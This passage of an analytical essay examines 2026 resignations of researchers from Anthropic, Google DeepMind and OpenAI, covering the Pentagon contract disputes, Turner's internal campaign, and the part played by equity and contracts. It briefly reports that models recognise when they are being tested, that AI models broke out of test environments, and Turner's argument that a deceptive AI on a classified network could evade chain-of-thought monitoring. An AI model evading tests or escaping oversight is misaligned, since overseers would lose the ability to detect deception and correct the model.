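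His stated reasons for leaving were much broader than AI. He thought the world faced a set of connected crises, and that "our wisdom must grow in equal measure to our capacity to affect the world". Gizmodo found that he called this a "poly-crisis" with a "meta-crisis" beneath it in a footnote, and cited a philosophy book on the subject. He planned to return to Britain, study poetry and "become invisible for a while", according to heise online's *AI security expert resigns from Anthropic, says the world is in danger*.

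Sharma's letter is mainly a warning from someone who was leaving, with a mild criticism of his employer. His reasons for going would still make sense without the remark about pressure at work, which would not by itself explain why he was giving up AI research for poetry.

Sharma's case is weak evidence about whether contracts keep people quiet, because someone might write a vague letter either because of a confidentiality agreement or because they had nothing specific to complain about. Anthropic had promised in 2024 that non-disparagement terms would not stop people from raising safety concerns, so Sharma could probably have been blunter without revealing anything secret. He may still speak more bluntly, and by Weisband and Franck's two-year rule, he has until February 2028 to turn his quiet exit into a protest.

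Equity didn't keep him at Anthropic either, and a poetry degree would not make up for any unvested shares he lost. But nobody outside the company knows how many he gave up, or whether he already owned enough not to care. He seems to have left because he thought the problem was bigger than AI and that he could work on it better elsewhere, rather than because he had lost faith in Anthropic's mission. He had led a research team and worked on transparency inside the company, so he had better access to its managers than most employees. Having that voice didn't keep him there, though he doesn't appear to have left because they ignored him.

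### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits and allow "all lawful use".

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree. According to Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to cancel the contract, invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude anyway, or label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would force other military contractors to stop using Claude.

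Turner argued that a promise to obey the law would permit most of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. American surveillance law predates AI that can combine huge numbers of scattered records into a profile of one person, so the government could lawfully use AI to work out who dislikes it, for example. The Pentagon was also the first to decide what was lawful, and it had defended strikes that independent experts considered possible war crimes.

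Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon applied the supply-chain label, which it normally reserves for compromised foreign firms. Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors had to stop using Claude even in their civilian work, but he later backed down. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In October, Anthropic listed the feud among the risks to investors, according to a headline in Fortune's *Dario Amodei* archive.

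OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the deadline. It said the deal protected the same two limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Google was still negotiating, and Turner thought that if Google also refused, other companies might find it easier to refuse.

### Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner's first complaint was different. After immigration officers killed two people in January, he learned that Google sold cloud services to suppliers of the agencies involved. The table shows what he did next, by his account.

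| Date in 2026 | What Turner did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February | Emailed the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud about immigration enforcement | None of them replied |
| 26 February | Posted in a DeepMind discussion channel, urging the industry to stand with Anthropic | More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart |
| Late February | Organised a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal without limits | About 250 people signed within a day or two |
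| March | Recruited signatories for a court brief in support of Anthropic | Dean signed, as did 18 DeepMind staff, 8 of them through Turner |
| 17 March | Asked Dean over lunch to lead a new review body | Dean did not take up the idea |
| 1 April | Sent Demis Hassabis a 25-page proposal for military contracts | Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who never gave him a verdict |
| Late April | Joined more than 600 colleagues in asking Google to refuse classified work | Google signed the Pentagon deal |
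| 9 June | Left Google DeepMind | He published his reasons in July |

Turner based his campaign on the belief that Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but would struggle to replace a handful of stars. He concentrated on Dean, who helped lead the Gemini models and had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. By the logic of Clark, Golder and Golder's model, Turner's own complaints had little influence because Google didn't need him much, so he tried to persuade someone more important to the company.

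He also chose a plan that did not depend on a group, because Google could offer a few senior people retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, and once some accepted, the others would doubt that leaving would achieve anything. Suppose five people each have an 80 per cent chance of refusing such an offer. All five would refuse only about a third of the time (0.8⁵), even if one person's acceptance did not discourage the others.

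The 25-page proposal set two limits. Google's AI could not help to choose and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, except in missile defence. It also could not turn bulk data into intelligence about people not already under investigation. The chief scientist would appoint seven senior staff, two of them from Google's cloud business, to advise on contracts. Managers could overrule them, but would have to disclose that they had done so in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. Turner conceded that the Pentagon would have rejected these terms, but he wanted Google to have a position it could defend when it turned down a deal.

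The campaign may have slowed the deal. In March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because its researchers had signed the court brief. The officials also remembered Project Maven. Turner had brought in nearly half of the DeepMind signatories, so he can reasonably claim some credit.

Google still signed the deal in April. Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 pm, and wrote that the company never announced it internally. The contract allows the AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Turner thought the words "should not" were unenforceable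 and the terms were weaker than OpenAI's.

### Google's defence

Google's managers told staff that the Pentagon would get access to the company's commercial models on standard terms, which they called "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Turner replied that such access usually lets a provider check how customers use its models, but Google could not do this on a classified network with no connection to the company. He was guessing at the technical arrangement, but the Pentagon seems very unlikely to send secret plans to Google's ordinary servers.

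Hassabis argued more broadly that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that AI companies therefore needed to work with governments. He said Google would still weigh benefits against harms and that "nothing's changed about our principles." That last claim is hard to accept, because in February 2025 he had co-written the announcement that removed the bans on weapons and surveillance. His argument about a more dangerous world is stronger, because a reasonable person could think that democracies need the best AI and that elected governments should decide how to use it. Turner answered that Google could have supplied AI for the uses it approved of and refused the rest.

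There is some evidence that Google's ethics reviews can stop a project. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially blamed a lack of resources. Turner credited the company for this. But reviewers need to know what a customer plans to do, and a contract that allows any lawful use doesn't require the customer to tell them.

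### What Turner's exit shows

Turner began thinking about leaving in February, when he realised that Google would probably sign the Pentagon contract. He also suspected that he might do better safety work elsewhere, and he believes he would have stayed only "a few more months" without the deal. The contract therefore brought his departure forward, but it probably had a bigger effect on whether he spoke publicly. If Google had refused the contract, he might have left quietly that autumn and not been counted among the public resignations.

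Turner forfeited any unvested shares when he resigned. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he wrote that he had not joined another AI company and was unemployed. He had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He thought money did affect other people, though. He argued that someone who stays to keep a "seat at the table" has shares, friends and a self-image that all depend on the company, which makes it harder to confront the company at the decisive moment.

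Contracts don't seem to have restricted him much, and he was probably free of DeepMind's non-compete rules because he seems to have lived in California. But he chose not to speak to reporters during the campaign or to quote private messages in his essay without permission. He admits that this removed material that would have supported his case. As a result, readers can't check what Dean or the policy staff told him, and Google's critics lost some of their best evidence.

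Mission fit explains Turner's exit better than money does. The deal went against the condition on which Hassabis had sold DeepMind, and against the 2018 weapons pledge, which DeepMind had signed as an organisation. Turner called the company an experiment in responsible governance and concluded that the experiment had failed. He tried every channel he could find before leaving, as Hirschman would expect of a loyal employee.

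His essay also connects the deal to the danger of losing control of AI, a link his critics and supporters have mostly overlooked. One of the best ways to catch a deceptive AI system is to read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Turner expects that nobody with the right training will do this inside a classified military network. A system trying to escape human control would then have both weak supervision and access to powerful people. Complaints about weapons and about losing control of AI are therefore more closely related than the usual labels suggest. But he put this argument in an appendix, so it wasn't his main reason for resigning, and his case remains a broad one.

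### Others who left over Pentagon deals

When Turner published his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left Google over the deal. René Mayrhofer, the director of Android platform security, announced his exit in June. *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell* (Mayrhofer, 2026) recalls that Google was "a different company" when he joined in 2017. He told colleagues that the classified deal had made his departure "unavoidable", according to Business Today (2026), and accused Google of quietly dropping its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because its AI models used so much energy. He didn't work at Google DeepMind, so he isn't one of its five public resignations.

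Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October. While still at DeepMind, Kirsch had published the essay *Trust is not Governance*, in which he reached much the same view as Turner about relying on well-meaning executives.

Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, on what she called "principle", as Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported. On the broad definition, her resignation, Zoë Hitzig's and David Robinson's make three public resignations from OpenAI in 2026.

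The Pentagon asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for roughly the same thing within a few months. Google and OpenAI agreed, and people at both resigned publicly over it. Anthropic refused, and nobody is known to have resigned from the company over military work. This is some of the best evidence that a lab's conduct can reduce the number of resignations as well as keep them quiet.

The comparison has weaknesses. Only a few people resigned. Anthropic's limits were also narrow, and it was willing to keep supplying the military for all other uses, so a pacifist had grounds to leave Anthropic too. People with strong objections to military work may also have been less likely to join a company that already had a Pentagon contract.

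### Jacob Coxon's four months at Anthropic

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September in seven social media posts. He mainly accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan reported. According to Stanciuc, Coxon believed that private companies should not be making such decisions alone, and he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, though he didn't dismiss it as fake.

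The next day he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what would come next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, for example by skipping steps in the oversight process. He also thought exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. He was also concerned that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust.

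Coxon's accusation of irresponsibility is therefore mostly a prediction from incentives. It may still be right, and waiting for proof of a fatal mistake would be a poor way to avoid one. But it is a different kind of evidence from Turner's complaint, which concerned a contract that Google had signed. Mills's headline called Coxon a whistleblower, although he exposed no wrongdoing. He came closest to a disclosure when he claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces the post, which names nobody.

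Several reports misstated how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Fortune published an Associated Press story, Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), under a headline about what he had seen "in 3 years of working at the lab", although the story itself made clear that the three years covered both companies. PBS ran its version under an accurate headline, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. The mistake matters because someone who leaves after three years has probably watched a company change, whereas Coxon had four months to judge it. Critics have claimed he was there for only six weeks, and paddo relays a report that he started in July. Coxon's own figure of four months is the better one to use unless a record emerges that contradicts it.

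Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He told Mills that employees' shares start to vest after six months, half the usual wait. If an eighth of a four-year grant vests at that point, staying two more months would have earned him $125,000 for every $1 million in his grant, at the price when he joined. He would also still have been there in November, when Anthropic listed. If the workforce grows by 152 per cent a year, about 37 per cent of employees joined in the past six months (1 − 1/√2.52) and would also get no shares if they left now.

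Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, though, and they probably made it easier to give up Anthropic's. People often stay at a company until their equity vests and can then more easily afford to leave. Coxon's OpenAI shares had already vested before his Anthropic equity gave him much reason to stay. The OpenAI shares also make his criticism more credible. He told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and a government limit on AI development would probably reduce the value of the shares he kept.

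There is no sign that a confidentiality contract kept him from saying more. His posts consist of opinions and general descriptions, and he had seen no safety breaches at Anthropic to reveal.

Coxon's case complicates the mission-fit explanation. He had moved to a lab where people took the danger more seriously than at his previous one, and he shared their concern. But he rejected their usual conclusion, that a careful company must get to superintelligence first. Recruiting people who understand the risk therefore doesn't guarantee that they will stay, because understanding it can be a reason either to stay or to leave.

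### Anthropic's reply, and whether he should have stayed

Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM described as setting out when to slow development, but the policy has contained no commitment to pause since February. The response also missed Coxon's point, since he hadn't claimed that Anthropic's safeguards were worse than anyone else's.

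Dario Amodei went further five days after the resignation. He told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as paddo quotes him, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported him saying, "We need to slow down." He and Coxon agreed about the risk but not the remedy. Coxon had suggested that the solution might need "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In an essay published the day before he spoke to CNN, Amodei wrote that pacing AI development did not mean halting training or technical progress.

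Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had failed to explain what people should do. Coxon's call for a ban partly answers this complaint, but he didn't explain who would enforce the ban or what would end it.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World raised a different objection, that Coxon would have done more good by staying to help Anthropic deal with these problems. This is generally a fair point, and four months is a short time to change a company. He had signed the July letter asking for a way to slow development, but nothing public shows that he pressed his managers to act. Still, it isn't clear what arguing would have achieved. Turner could try to persuade managers who had disagreed with him or ignored him, but Coxon's chief executive already shared most of his fears and was continuing anyway because of what competitors might do. An employee can't remove competitive pressure by complaining to his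 manager. Going public at least put the case to voters and politicians, who could apply the same rules to every lab.

### Why his post spread so far

Coxon's first post had more than 115 million views within a day. Paddo's figures for three announcements show how unusual that was.

| Person and date | Lab | Job | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI | Co-lead of Superalignment | 6 million |
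| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Anthropic | Head of Safeguards Research | About 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic | Training researcher | 169 million after five days |

Anthropic's safety branding may have drawn more attention to the resignation, because an insider calling a company reckless is bigger news when the company presents itself as careful. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) called his departure "all the more striking" because responsible development is central to Anthropic's identity, and Mills made the same observation.

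Reputation can't be the whole explanation. Sharma left the same company in the same year, from a more senior safety job, and reached a sixth of Leike's audience. He made no clear accusation. A company's reputation probably amplifies an accusation of recklessness, because the accusation contradicts it, but does little for a farewell letter that praises the employer.

Coxon also had help that neither Leike nor Sharma had. Paddo credits the replies from current colleagues, who confirmed Coxon's account within hours. The timing also helped, because AI models had broken out of their test environments that summer and both companies were preparing to list their shares. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his posts appeared, so he had evidently planned the publicity. Amodei's agreement came too late to explain much of the attention, because about two-thirds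 of the 169 million views came on the first day.

These causes are hard to separate. Anthropic's reputation may partly explain the colleagues' replies, since the company recruits people who worry about extinction and lets them say so. At a lab with a more guarded culture, colleagues might not have replied to the same post. If so, a reputation for safety gives a lab fewer resignations but makes each serious one more damaging. Coxon reached far more people than Leike and Sharma together, so the number of resignations is a poor measure of the public pressure on a company.

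### The people who said nothing

The accounts of these three men can't show how much money and contracts matter to the people who kept quiet. Accounts from those who spoke can also mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people leave a lab over safety and half of them have signed a lifetime ban on criticism. One in five of the 50 who are free to talk does so, which gives 10 public resignations. The ban cuts that rate to one in 50 among those who signed, which gives one more. Ten of the 11 people who spoke would then honestly report that no contract had restricted them, even though the ban had silenced nine others.

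Turner's campaign gives a rough idea of how many people may have objected without resigning publicly. About 250 colleagues signed his petition against a deal without limits. Some of his posts in the discussion channel also let people hint that they would leave if Google signed, and several senior employees signalled that they would back Dean if he confronted the chief executive. Even if Kirsch and Liguori signed the petition, only three signatories, or just over 1 per cent, are known to have resigned publicly over the contract. The others may have decided that the deal was tolerable, stayed for their shares, or left without saying why. Turner suspected that fear of the Trump administration held back the most senior people, but he was guessing at their motives.

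More is known about Dean than about the others who left quietly. Before he and three colleagues left in August, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reportedly tried in several meetings to persuade them to stay. They told a reporter they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up.
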